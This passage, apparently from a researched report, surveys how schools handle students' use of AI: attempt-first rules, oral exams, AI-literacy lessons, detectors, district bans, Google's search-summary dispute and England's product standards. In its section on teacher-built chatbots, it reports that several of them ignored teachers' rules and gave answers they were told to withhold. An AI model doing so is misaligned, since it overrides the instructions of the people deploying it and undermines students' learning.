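Under an attempt-first rule, students work alone before they may ask a chatbot for help. In a maths lesson, they might work on a problem on paper for ten minutes and show the teacher their work before opening a laptop. This should reduce bypassed learning, because students have to recall what they know, and those who get stuck can ask about one step instead of the whole problem.

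Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, tested something similar with 105 university students, who read three short texts about social media and answered questions on each. Some could use a chatbot throughout, while others had no access. For the rest, software trained to favour waiting until a student had struggled determined when to unlock the chatbot. Everyone then played a drawing game to take their minds off the texts, and took a test without AI.

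| Access to the chatbot | Average test score out of 8 | Average number of requests to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 4.03 | 11.25 |
| When the software unlocked it | 5.11 | 2.46 |
| Never | 5.25 | 0 |

Students with delayed access to the chatbot did better than students with unrestricted access, by 0.59 SD. But they did no better than students with no chatbot, and 43% of them never used AI, so the result may just mean that less AI was better than more. The experimenter had also urged students to use the chatbot in any way they found helpful, including pasting in the questions, which probably made unrestricted access look worse than it usually is.

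The benefit of starting alone may depend on how much time people have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 American adults seven documents about a polluted water supply and asked them to write an essay on whether the town should accept the polluter's offer. With ten minutes, those who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With thirty minutes, those who began alone tended to write better essays. Also in the thirty-minute condition, people who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than those who never had it.

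A teacher who fits both an unaided attempt and a chatbot session into one short lesson may therefore get worse essays. That could be worth it if students learn more from the attempt, but neither experiment involved schoolchildren, and rules requiring students to try first without AI appear to be untested in schools.

The main drawback is the lesson time required, and a complete beginner may gain nothing from that time. A student who has never seen an equation with brackets would probably learn more by studying a worked example and then attempting a similar equation alone. Teachers should also avoid marking these attempts for correctness, because marking would give students a reason to copy.

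### Marking the process and collecting the AI material

If only the finished essay earns marks, students have an incentive to let AI write it. A teacher can weaken that incentive by also giving marks for the plan, the drafts and the student's explanation of their choices. British exam boards already ask for some of this in coursework. Under their joint rules on AI, JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), teachers should look at intermediate stages to check that the final piece follows naturally from them, and consider a short conversation to find out whether the student understands the work.

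The boards wrote these rules to establish who did the work, and nobody seems to have tested in schools whether marking the process improves learning. A chatbot can also produce a plan, a clumsy first draft and a list of revisions as easily as an essay. Marks for the process are therefore reliable only if the teacher sees some of it happen, for instance by having students plan by hand in class and collecting the plans.

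Students who use AI in this coursework must also hand in their questions and the AI's answers in a form they can't edit, such as a screenshot. They must explain how they used the answers, and they earn no marks for what the AI did. One of the Chinese art teachers wanted to collect generated pictures for a similar reason. Rogers would also have students record which ideas were their own and what they disagreed with in the chatbot's answers. Writing that commentary could make them think about the answers, though a student can still submit one acceptable chat and leave out another.

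Reading students' chats with AI takes a long time. In one university programming class, 22 students had 230 sessions with an AI tutor, which would take a teacher 11.5 hours to read at three minutes each. Ma, Ren and colleagues (2026) add in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* that students may stop asking candid questions if they know a teacher will read everything. The researchers built software that summarises each session and points out possible problems, such as copying. Six university instructors tried it and liked it, but the trial did not test whether it helped anyone learn.

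### Writing in class and answering aloud

Coster (2026), in *How teachers are remaking classrooms for the AI age*, reports that Tristen Chang, a sixth-grade humanities teacher in San Francisco, has replaced take-home essays with oral exams in which she asks students 15 questions. Supervised writing and speaking make it harder for students to have AI do their homework and give teachers better evidence of what students know.

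Medina, who teaches English and special education in New York, writes in *Protecting Student Cognition in the Age of AI* that she receives fluent literary analysis from students who struggle to organise a few paragraphs with pencil and paper. She also cites an economics course at Brown University where students averaged nearly 96% on a take-home midterm. The professor suspected AI use and moved the final into a supervised room, where the average fell to under 49%. A final can be harder than a midterm, so AI may not explain the whole gap.

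These cases show that unsupervised work can be poor evidence of learning, but they don't show that supervised work teaches more. Some benefit is likely, because students who expect to explain an essay aloud have a reason to understand it, and answering questions is retrieval practice. But there seems to be no school trial of either change.

Supervision also narrows what a teacher can assess. For example, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, notes in *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) that if an exam board cuts off the internet, students can no longer show the full range of their research skills. Supervision also only works if someone checks the equipment. JCQ describes a GCSE religious studies candidate who was able to use AI during the exam because the school had left the word processor connected to the internet.

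### Lessons in checking AI output

Lessons in checking AI address the other part of over-reliance, which is accepting wrong or useless answers. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues report on a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned why chatbots make mistakes, then practised judging answers and improving their questions. Two days later, they and classmates who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed.

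| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor suggested question | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20, with AI | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference in scores is about 0.3 SD, but it measures task performance, because pupils had the chatbot throughout. The researchers also assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random and had no earlier science marks to compare, so the workshop group may already have been slightly better at science. The result for follow-up questions is more convincing, because the gap is large and the workshop taught pupils to ask them.

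A shorter lesson had a worse outcome. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Some, chosen at random, read a text of about four minutes on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly, while the others read only its general introduction. All of them then judged ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles, four of which were answered wrongly. Those who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% for the others. Overall, they misjudged about 3.4 of the eight answers, compared with 3.0. The full text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at finding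 mistakes.

The French pupils had two hours and a lot of practice, which may explain why they did better. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* provides a ready-made one-hour lesson on lateral reading, which means checking a claim against other sources. Such lessons can't replace knowledge of the subject, though, and PISA found no link, on average, between assessing AI output and science scores after adjusting for wealth.

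Some teachers have students mark a chatbot's work instead of doing their own. *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026) tested this in a university algorithms course and found neither clear harm nor clear benefit to learning. Most students said the assignments hadn't changed how they studied. The researchers suggest asking students for more than a grade, such as the first faulty step, an example on which the method fails and a corrected version. A school maths teacher could do the same without AI by writing a wrong solution by hand.

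### Prompts to reflect

Software can also interrupt students with questions such as "What have you understood so far?" or "Which view have you not considered?" *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (Singh, 2025) tested such prompts with 40 university students searching with an AI tool. The students explored more topics and asked more follow-up questions. These changes in how they searched are encouraging, but they don't show that the students knew more a week later.

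*Relying on LLMs* (2026), a paper on university computing, cites earlier work in which teaching students to reflect reduced answer-copying and improved performance. It also expresses doubt that the method carries over from maths and programming to writing, where students often paste in generated text word for word. A teacher can easily put reflection questions on a worksheet, but they may do little for a student in a hurry, who can have a chatbot answer them.

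### A poster on a future city

A teacher can limit AI to named stages of a project instead of allowing or banning it throughout. Suppose a class of 11-year-olds is working in groups to make posters of a future city. The goal is for each pupil to be able to name a problem that cities face, design something to reduce it and explain one drawback of the design. Attractive pictures and correct spelling are welcome but not the goal.

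| Step | Would AI replace the learning? | Rule | Evidence from pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about floods, heat and traffic | No, if pupils then use the facts themselves | The teacher puts the class's questions to a chatbot on the big screen | One fact each, checked in a book |
| Think of designs | Yes | No AI. Everyone sketches two ideas before the group talks | Two named sketches each |
| Choose a design | Yes | No AI | A sentence on why the group dropped another idea |
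| Look for drawbacks | Partly | Pupils write one down first, then the teacher asks the chatbot for more | One of its suggestions that they accepted or rejected, with a reason |
| Draw the poster | It would replace drawing practice | By hand, with photographs of real buildings for reference | The poster |
| Correct the captions | No | A spell-checker or chatbot may help | None needed |
| Explain the poster | Yes | No AI | Each pupil answers two questions aloud |
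| A week later, plan for a city short of water | Yes | No AI, ten minutes on paper | A new design and one drawback |

When the teacher operates the chatbot, pupils don't have to work out what to type, which should reduce diverted attention. But they get no practice at using it themselves, and the class won't have time for everyone's question. The ban on image generators is partly meant to save time, since a group could easily spend a lesson generating new versions of the skyline. If the goal were to learn to direct an image generator, refining the images would be part of the project and the teacher would mark it.

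The last task, designing for a new problem, matters most because it is harder to do with borrowed ideas. A group can take the idea of hanging gardens from a chatbot and explain it quite well, and so can a pupil who let the rest of the group do the thinking.

Nobody has tested this plan, and there is little evidence for staged AI use. The Middlebury undergraduates who asked AI for explanations kept their gains, but nobody had limited them to that use. Rogers suggests letting students use AI to make starting a task easier, then having them put their effort into checking and improving what it produced. In a small experiment she ran, 20 people made simulated investments with two kinds of AI assistant. They made better decisions with the one that first asked for their reasons than with the one that simply made recommendations, although they found writing the reasons burdensome and liked the other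 assistant's new ideas.

For the poster, that favours asking pupils for their own ideas first, because the task is meant to give them practice in having ideas. A chatbot is more useful once they have a plan for it to criticise. In *The Day the Take-Home Essay Died*, a teacher's account of redesigning her assignments, Clark calls AI in this role a "cognitive sparring partner".

### Chatbots that teachers set up themselves

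A teacher could also write the chatbot's instructions so that it helps with one stage and refuses to do the rest. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (Riahi, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports on 27 American middle-school teachers, about two-thirds of them science teachers, who tried this at summer workshops. After a 20-minute introduction, they had about an hour to build and test a chatbot. They described its purpose and wrote its rules in ordinary language, and could choose among six AI models.

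Many wanted help that adapted to each student's level, and about 12 talked about controlling that help so that students still did the thinking. One set up a science mentor to break problems down "without giving direct answers". Another imagined "a little mini teacher while I work with the kids that are really lost".

The researchers then had an AI model rate the chatbots' replies to the teachers' test messages, after checking a sample of its ratings by hand:

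| What the replies had to do | Chatbots that passed, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Respond to the message | 24 (89%) |
| Keep to the chosen character and tone | 22 (81%) |
| Follow the teacher's rules | 19 (70%) |
| Serve the teacher's stated purpose | 16 (59%) |

The purpose score may be too harsh, because a purpose such as planning a whole experiment is hard to achieve in a single reply. The failures to follow rules are more worrying. One teacher told a chatbot not to give the answer, but "the one model gave the answer and the other didn't". Chatbots did follow other rules. For example, one about the water cycle refused to answer an unrelated question.

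These were first attempts, and more time might have fixed many of them. But teachers wrote the test messages, and students who want an answer will probably push harder. Before using such a chatbot in class, a teacher should ask it for the answer in several different ways, using the same model that the students will have. The study included no lessons with students, so it can't show whether even a chatbot that works as intended improves their learning.

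### Marking time and students who depend on tools

A teacher with five classes of 30 who talks to every student about an essay for three minutes needs seven and a half hours. Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) asks school leaders to give teachers time for such conversations, but many schools will struggle to find it. It is cheaper to pick five students at random from each class, which takes 75 minutes. Over six assignments, a student's chance of being picked at least once is:

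1 − (25/30)⁶ ≈ 67%

That might be enough to make students prepare, although nobody has tested it. It also leaves most essays unchecked each time, so it suits homework better than work that decides a final grade.

Some students need tools to take part at all. Rogers cites a survey in which neurodivergent students said ChatGPT helped them understand topics, organise their ideas and choose words. A 40-minute handwritten essay can be a poor test of what a student with dyslexia knows about history, and an oral exam can be as unfair to a student who stammers or is still learning English.

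These students can break strict rules without realising it. JCQ describes an A-level art student who researched in their own language and translated the notes with DeepL, not realising at first that it used AI. The student had not acknowledged the tool and received zero for the component. The exam board was concerned that it could no longer tell which ideas were the student's own. A rule that named translation software and included instructions for declaring it might have prevented the problem.

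Medina describes her job as removing barriers while leaving the thinking to students. For a history essay, that could mean allowing translated instructions, dictation or a laptop without internet access, and letting a student choose between speaking and writing. Whether to help with organising ideas is harder to decide, because that is often what an essay is meant to teach. The teacher could supply an outline at first and give less of it each time. Some students would still get lower marks than they would with a chatbot, and the teacher should tell them why.

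### False accusations from AI detectors

AI detectors can make mistakes, so they may not spare teachers the work of changing assignments. They estimate whether a chatbot wrote a text, mostly from how predictable the words are, since chatbots tend to choose common combinations. JCQ cautions that detectors rate AI text as less likely to be AI-written once a student has edited it, and that their accuracy also depends on things such as the writer's command of English. A student who carefully edits copied text may therefore avoid detection, while one who writes in simple, conventional English may come under suspicion.

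Even a fairly good detector can accuse many innocent students. Suppose that a chatbot wrote 20 of 200 essays, and that a detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented:

AI essays flagged = 20 × 0.80 = 16

honest essays flagged = 180 × 0.05 = 9

share of flagged students who are innocent = 9 / 25 = 36%

If only five students had used AI, about 70% of the flagged students would be innocent. JCQ suggests that a second detector may help, but two detectors that both look for predictable words could easily misjudge the same student. Ofqual tells exam boards to treat detectors as one source of evidence and never as the deciding one. A teacher with doubts can compare the essay with the student's classwork and ask how the student wrote it, though a nervous student may explain honest work badly.

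### Practice lost when homework goes

Toppo reports that some teachers have responded to AI by no longer assigning homework. This stops students from outsourcing homework, but it also takes practice away from those who were doing the work themselves. In the Chinese county, students spent about 64 minutes on an assignment before they used AI. Moving even half of that work into lessons would take about 32 minutes of class time per assignment, presumably leaving less time for teaching.

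A teacher could instead keep the homework but give no marks for it, then set a short quiz on similar problems in the next lesson. Students would gain no marks by copying, but they might still do it because, as Ofqual notes, they may see AI use as more acceptable when little depends on the work. A bad quiz result might not change their habits either. The Turkish students kept asking for answers even after three exams without the chatbot, although their practice work also counted towards their grades. The quiz would at least show the teacher within a day or two who needs help, and it would give students more practice.

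## Rules for schools and software makers

Teachers set homework, but school districts, governments and software companies decide which AI tools students can open on a school laptop. These groups disagreed openly in 2026, when the two largest American districts restricted AI and Google told schools that they couldn't have its search engine without AI.

### What students should be allowed to use

Some researchers would keep general-purpose chatbots away from school students. Heather Schwartz (2026), in *When AI Does the Homework, Students Lose the Skills That Matter Most*, says she advised an AI committee of the Los Angeles school board that no student up to grade 12 should have access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or the AI summaries above Google's search results. She thinks students mostly use these tools to avoid thinking. She cites the lead researcher on the Instruction Partners classroom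 visits, who watched students type a question into Google and paste in the AI summary as their answer, usually without reading it. She sees some promise in AI tutors that hold back answers.

Schwartz also cites the fall in exam scores in the Chinese county. Those students appear to have used chatbots such as Doubao to do their homework, so blocking chatbots on school devices would probably have prevented little of the harm. She therefore also wants controls on the chatbots themselves, so that they don't do children's schoolwork outside the classroom either. Such controls would be hard to build, because a 15-year-old with a worksheet on percentages and an adult comparing two loans can type almost the same question.

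In its Digital Education Outlook for 2026, the OECD favours guided use and tools built for teaching. Andreas Schleicher, who directs its education work, wants AI to be "a scaffold, not a crutch". In its PISA report, the OECD adds that more access to AI is unlikely to help students unless schools also invest in guidance on using it. Schwartz and the OECD could both accept a well-made AI tutor. But a supervised lesson in which 15-year-olds look for mistakes in ChatGPT's account of the Russian Revolution would fit the OECD's advice and break Schwartz's rule. Both sides have reason to be modest in their claims about AI tutors, since the largest trials found small gains or none.

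Others argue that students must learn to use the tools they will meet at work. Google makes this case in a guide for parents. The guide quotes the head of an online safety organisation, who says most teenagers and parents consider generative AI skills an important part of the future. Google has an obvious interest here, but some of its critics share the concern. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the Los Angeles committee, told Dale (2026) that the district had to protect students while also preparing them for the world they will enter after school.

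The argument is strongest for students who have nobody at home to teach them about AI. PISA found that richer students were already more likely to have lessons in judging AI output, so a school that taught nothing about AI could widen the gap. But students don't need a chatbot for their history homework to learn how chatbots work. The French pupils who learned to question a chatbot's answers did so in a two-hour workshop. The software will also probably be very different by the time a 10-year-old starts work.

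### Restrictions by districts and governments

New York and Los Angeles announced their restrictions within hours of each other in early September 2026. According to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), New York blocked AI for roughly 600,000 students up to grade 8 and limited high-school students to specific uses. Dale's *How will LAUSD students use AI?* reports that Los Angeles had previously allowed students aged 13 and over to use AI tools. It now blocks generative AI for all students on the laptops and tablets it issues. Both restrictions last one year, and both districts said they would use the time to write policies.

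Schools can block the website of a chatbot such as ChatGPT fairly easily, but companies also build generative AI into programs that students need for other reasons, such as a word processor with a "help me write" button. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Education Week that switching off generative AI for entire schools is very difficult and perhaps impossible.

New York's rule could produce useful evidence because it changes after grade 8. Researchers could compare how scores in grades 8 and 9 change, using the same difference-in-differences method as the study in China. The difference in policy is fairly small, though, since high-school students face limits too, and students in both grades can use chatbots at home.

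China also sets limits by age. In May 2025, its education ministry issued guidelines that bar primary pupils from using open-ended generative AI on their own, though teachers may use it with them in class. The dragon-making lessons, with an adult at each group's laptop, would probably have met this rule. Older students have more freedom, but they may not copy AI output as their answer to homework or an exam. The exam records from the Chinese county end a month after the guidelines came out and cover only grades 7 to 12, so they can't show whether the guidelines work.

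Federal guidance in the United States has focused more on funding than on how students use AI. In July 2025, the Department of Education told schools that they could spend federal grants on AI for teaching materials, tutoring and careers advice, as long as educators led its use. States and districts decide when students may use AI. Ohio, for example, requires every district to have an AI policy, according to Education Week.

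### The dispute over Google's search summaries

Google is the main supplier of classroom technology in the United States, so its decisions can undo those made by school districts. In August 2026, Google (2026) extended the Gemini chatbot in Google Classroom, its software for setting and collecting work, to students of all ages. Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom* describes the feature as on by default, though administrators can turn it off. A school that adopted Classroom to hand out worksheets could therefore get a chatbot it had not chosen. The company says it announced the change in June to give schools time to prepare, but Michael Martin, principal of a high school in Plymouth, Ohio, told Education Week that he learned of it from a news story.

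Schools can turn off Gemini in Classroom, but Google offers no such setting for the AI in its search engine, which includes AI Overviews (the summaries above the links) and AI Mode (a chat version). eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* warns that a school can block Gemini and enforce SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit content, while students still get AI answers.

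Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* reports that these search features completed all 180 assignments in its test. Google told PBS News, in *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*, that Common Sense Media had tested a narrow set of "ambiguous and contrived queries". That may be a fair criticism of the report's other tests, which covered matters such as suicide risk, but it is a weak response on homework, because observers have seen students paste the features' AI summaries straight into their work. The completed assignments may still contain errors, since the head of the American Association of School Librarians told K-12 Dive that many of the summaries are inaccurate.

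On 3 November, Google announced that it would turn off Gemini and search by default in primary and secondary schools, and let administrators turn each one on. It said that this would give schools more choice. But a school that rejects AI would also lose Google Search. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a Google vice president's explanation that "Search and AI are deeply integrated". Google at first set no date for the change, but *Parents across 8 states sue Google over AI in schools* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that schools could lose search at the start of 2027.

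At a committee meeting on a Friday, Gonez called the announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). By the following Monday, the summaries had disappeared from searches on Los Angeles school devices. The district probably used another company's software to remove them, while Fairfax County built its own plug-in. These workarounds show that students can use Google without seeing the summaries, however hard it is for Google to separate the two in its own systems. But schools may have to pay for a workaround, and it might stop working when Google next changes its results page.

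At the start of December, parents from eight states asked a federal court to make Google remove Gemini from its education products. Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers also called on the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Google was breaking competition law. Some districts are considering other search engines, which might solve the immediate problem, but the new supplier could also add AI later.

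### England's standards for AI products

England's government has put more of the responsibility on software makers. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out safety standards for AI products used in schools. The department first published the standards in January 2025 and added a section on cognitive development a year later. The standards are guidance, mainly for developers and suppliers, and schools can use them to judge a product.

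Under this section, a product for students should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. It should:

- ask for a first step, or for what the student already understands, before it explains anything
- start with hints or partial steps and add detail gradually
- show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt"
- make it harder to switch from a coaching mode to one that gives answers more freely, or require a teacher's approval

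The product should also report cognitive offloading to teachers, including how often students ask it to do their thinking and how often it does so. Suppose a class makes 200 such requests in a week and the tutor does the thinking in 30 of them. The teacher would learn that students often want answers and that the tutor did not comply 85% of the time. Signs of offloading include pasting text into an answer box, clicking to reveal a solution, and accepting an automatic suggestion that fills in most of an answer. A student who types out an answer from a phone would show none of these signs, and a student who dictates an essay in another program because of dyslexia and then pastes it in might wrongly appear to be cheating.

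The Turkish trial supports the general approach, but the restriction on worked examples is harder to justify, given how much they help beginners. The department allows exceptions in specific cases, such as reviewing prior knowledge, but students who already know the material need worked examples least. Allowing worked examples for new material, and then having students solve a similar problem without help, would fit the evidence better.

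Software also has difficulty judging whether an attempt is "genuine". A product that counts any typed answer as an attempt would reward guessing. The department is working with the University of Oxford, which has asked people to send in examples of how the standards could work in practice (*Call for Submissions*). Tim Davies, who works on involving students in such decisions, suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet the standards (*Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, 2026).

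English schools, like American districts, face the problem of AI arriving inside other software. In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether schools and parents would have to consent before primary pupils got AI features in products such as Google Workspace. The minister, Olivia Bailey (2026), replied in *Primary Education* by pointing to the standards and saying that schools should weigh the benefits and risks of any use by pupils. Under the standards, a developer that adds a feature should review the product's purpose and indicate any new uses, but this falls short of asking for consent.

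### Study modes that students can leave

Companies have added teaching modes to their general-purpose chatbots. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode, students could turn it on and off in the middle of a conversation.

Google's equivalent is Guided Learning. In the November announcement, *Designing responsible AI for learning*, Chris Phillips (2026) said the company would bring it to Search and Google Classroom to encourage critical thinking. Meltzer (2026), in *Google promises to stop doing students' homework for them*, notes that by Google's count Classroom has 150 million users, so a good default could affect a lot of schoolwork. Common Sense Media could check the promise by rerunning its 180 assignments with Guided Learning on, typing "just tell me" after each hint, and measuring what proportion the software still completes.

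Schwartz has yet to see a "tutor" or "teen" mode in a general-purpose chatbot that fully works as hoped. A school should find out who can turn the mode off. If only a teacher can, the mode works much like an AI tutor, at least on the school's accounts, but if students can, it depends on their self-control. England's standards leave room for something in between, because an "Are you sure?" box could count as making the mode harder to turn off, though it would hardly delay a student facing a deadline.

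### Phone bans and device guidelines

Blocking ChatGPT on school laptops has little effect on a student who can use it on a phone in class. Phone bans could close that gap. By 2025, nearly half of students in OECD countries attended schools that banned phones from the premises, up from 34% in 2022, according to the OECD. About 71% attended schools with formal guidelines on using digital devices in particular subjects.

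In schools with phone bans, 27% of students reported in PISA that devices distracted people in most or all science lessons, compared with 29% in schools that had only subject guidelines and 32% in schools with neither. In a class of 30, the gap between 27% and 32% is one or two students. General statements about device use and classes on responsible internet behaviour had no clear link with distraction.

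After adjusting for family background, students in schools with phone bans scored an average of 4 points lower in science, or about 0.04 SD, while scores were no different in schools with subject guidelines. Scores were lower under bans in 21 education systems and higher in ten. The OECD warns that its data can't show cause and effect, and suggests that systems with weak results may have been more likely to introduce bans. Schools with more distracted students may also have been more likely to ban phones, in which case the bans could have reduced distraction by more than five points. The figures also depend on principals' reports of whether their school had a ban, and a ban can be strict in one school and widely ignored in another.

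None of this measures how phone bans affect AI use, though a ban probably makes it harder to use a chatbot secretly in class.

### Homework on a private phone

Most of these rules lose their force when students go home:

| Rule | What it covers at school | What it covers on a student's own phone at home |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions in New York and Los Angeles | Chatbots on school devices | Nothing, if the student uses a personal account |
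| Software that hides Google's AI summaries | Searches on school devices | Nothing |
| China's guidelines | Use by primary pupils without an adult, and copied answers | The same, but only if an adult notices |
| England's standards | Products that a school provides | Those products only, not other chatbots |
| Study modes | Conversations in which the mode is on | The same, until the student leaves the mode |
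| Phone bans | The school day | Nothing |

England's standards come closest to dealing with private phones. When students log in with a school account, a product should filter harmful content on any device, including their own. The department does not separately state that its rules on holding back answers also apply on any device. A tutor that runs on the school's account would normally hold back answers on a phone too, but the student can still close it and open Gemini.

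Parents have few better options. Google's Family Link lets them turn off the Gemini app on a child's account, but eWeek found no documented setting that removes AI answers and keeps ordinary search results. They can block Google, but that would also block many searches children make for honest homework. Many families would notice the loss, since about 75% of American teenagers and pre-teens already use the AI answers in search results, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*.

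School restrictions can still be worthwhile. A student who can't use a chatbot during maths lessons gets some practice every day, even if they use one at home. But if a district blocks AI on its laptops and continues to give marks for unsupervised essays, students still have the main incentive to outsource their work.

### What to ask before buying

Under England's standards, suppliers should not exaggerate what a product can do and should support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". When a supplier makes a claim about learning, a school should ask for a randomised trial in which students of a similar age were tested without AI, preferably weeks later. The comparison group should have had as much practice, and the results should cover everyone who was offered the product, not just its keenest users.

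A school can't replace such a trial with its own pilot. If it randomly assigns *n* students to use a tutor and *n* to go without, it has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size:

detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2/*n*) SD

With 100 students in each group, the smallest effect a school could reliably detect is about 0.40 SD, several times the gain in Tennessee. If the school has earlier test scores that explain half of the variation in the results, the figure falls to about 0.28 SD. Without earlier scores, the school would need nearly 1,600 students in each group to detect 0.1 SD. A term's pilot in a few classes will therefore probably miss a realistic benefit, and any large gain it finds could be luck.

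A pilot is much better at showing whether students use the product. Suppose a tutor costs $15 per student and a school buys it for all 600 of its students:

total cost = 600 × 15 = $9,000

If only 5% of students use a program as much as the supplier recommends, which is a common rate for learning software, the school is paying $9,000 for 30 students, or $300 each.

eWeek advises buyers to check which safeguards apply to which accounts and languages, and to ask for test results by age and a record of safety-related changes. That record is important because a trial tests one version of a product, and the company may replace the model behind it before the school year ends. The supplier should be able to say what it tested again after the last update.

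The contract should also cover new features. A district could require the supplier to give notice before adding any AI feature, provide a separate switch for it, and leave it off by default. The district could also reserve the right to end the contract without penalty if the supplier refuses. A single school has little chance of getting such terms from a company the size of Google, so districts or states would probably have to negotiate together.
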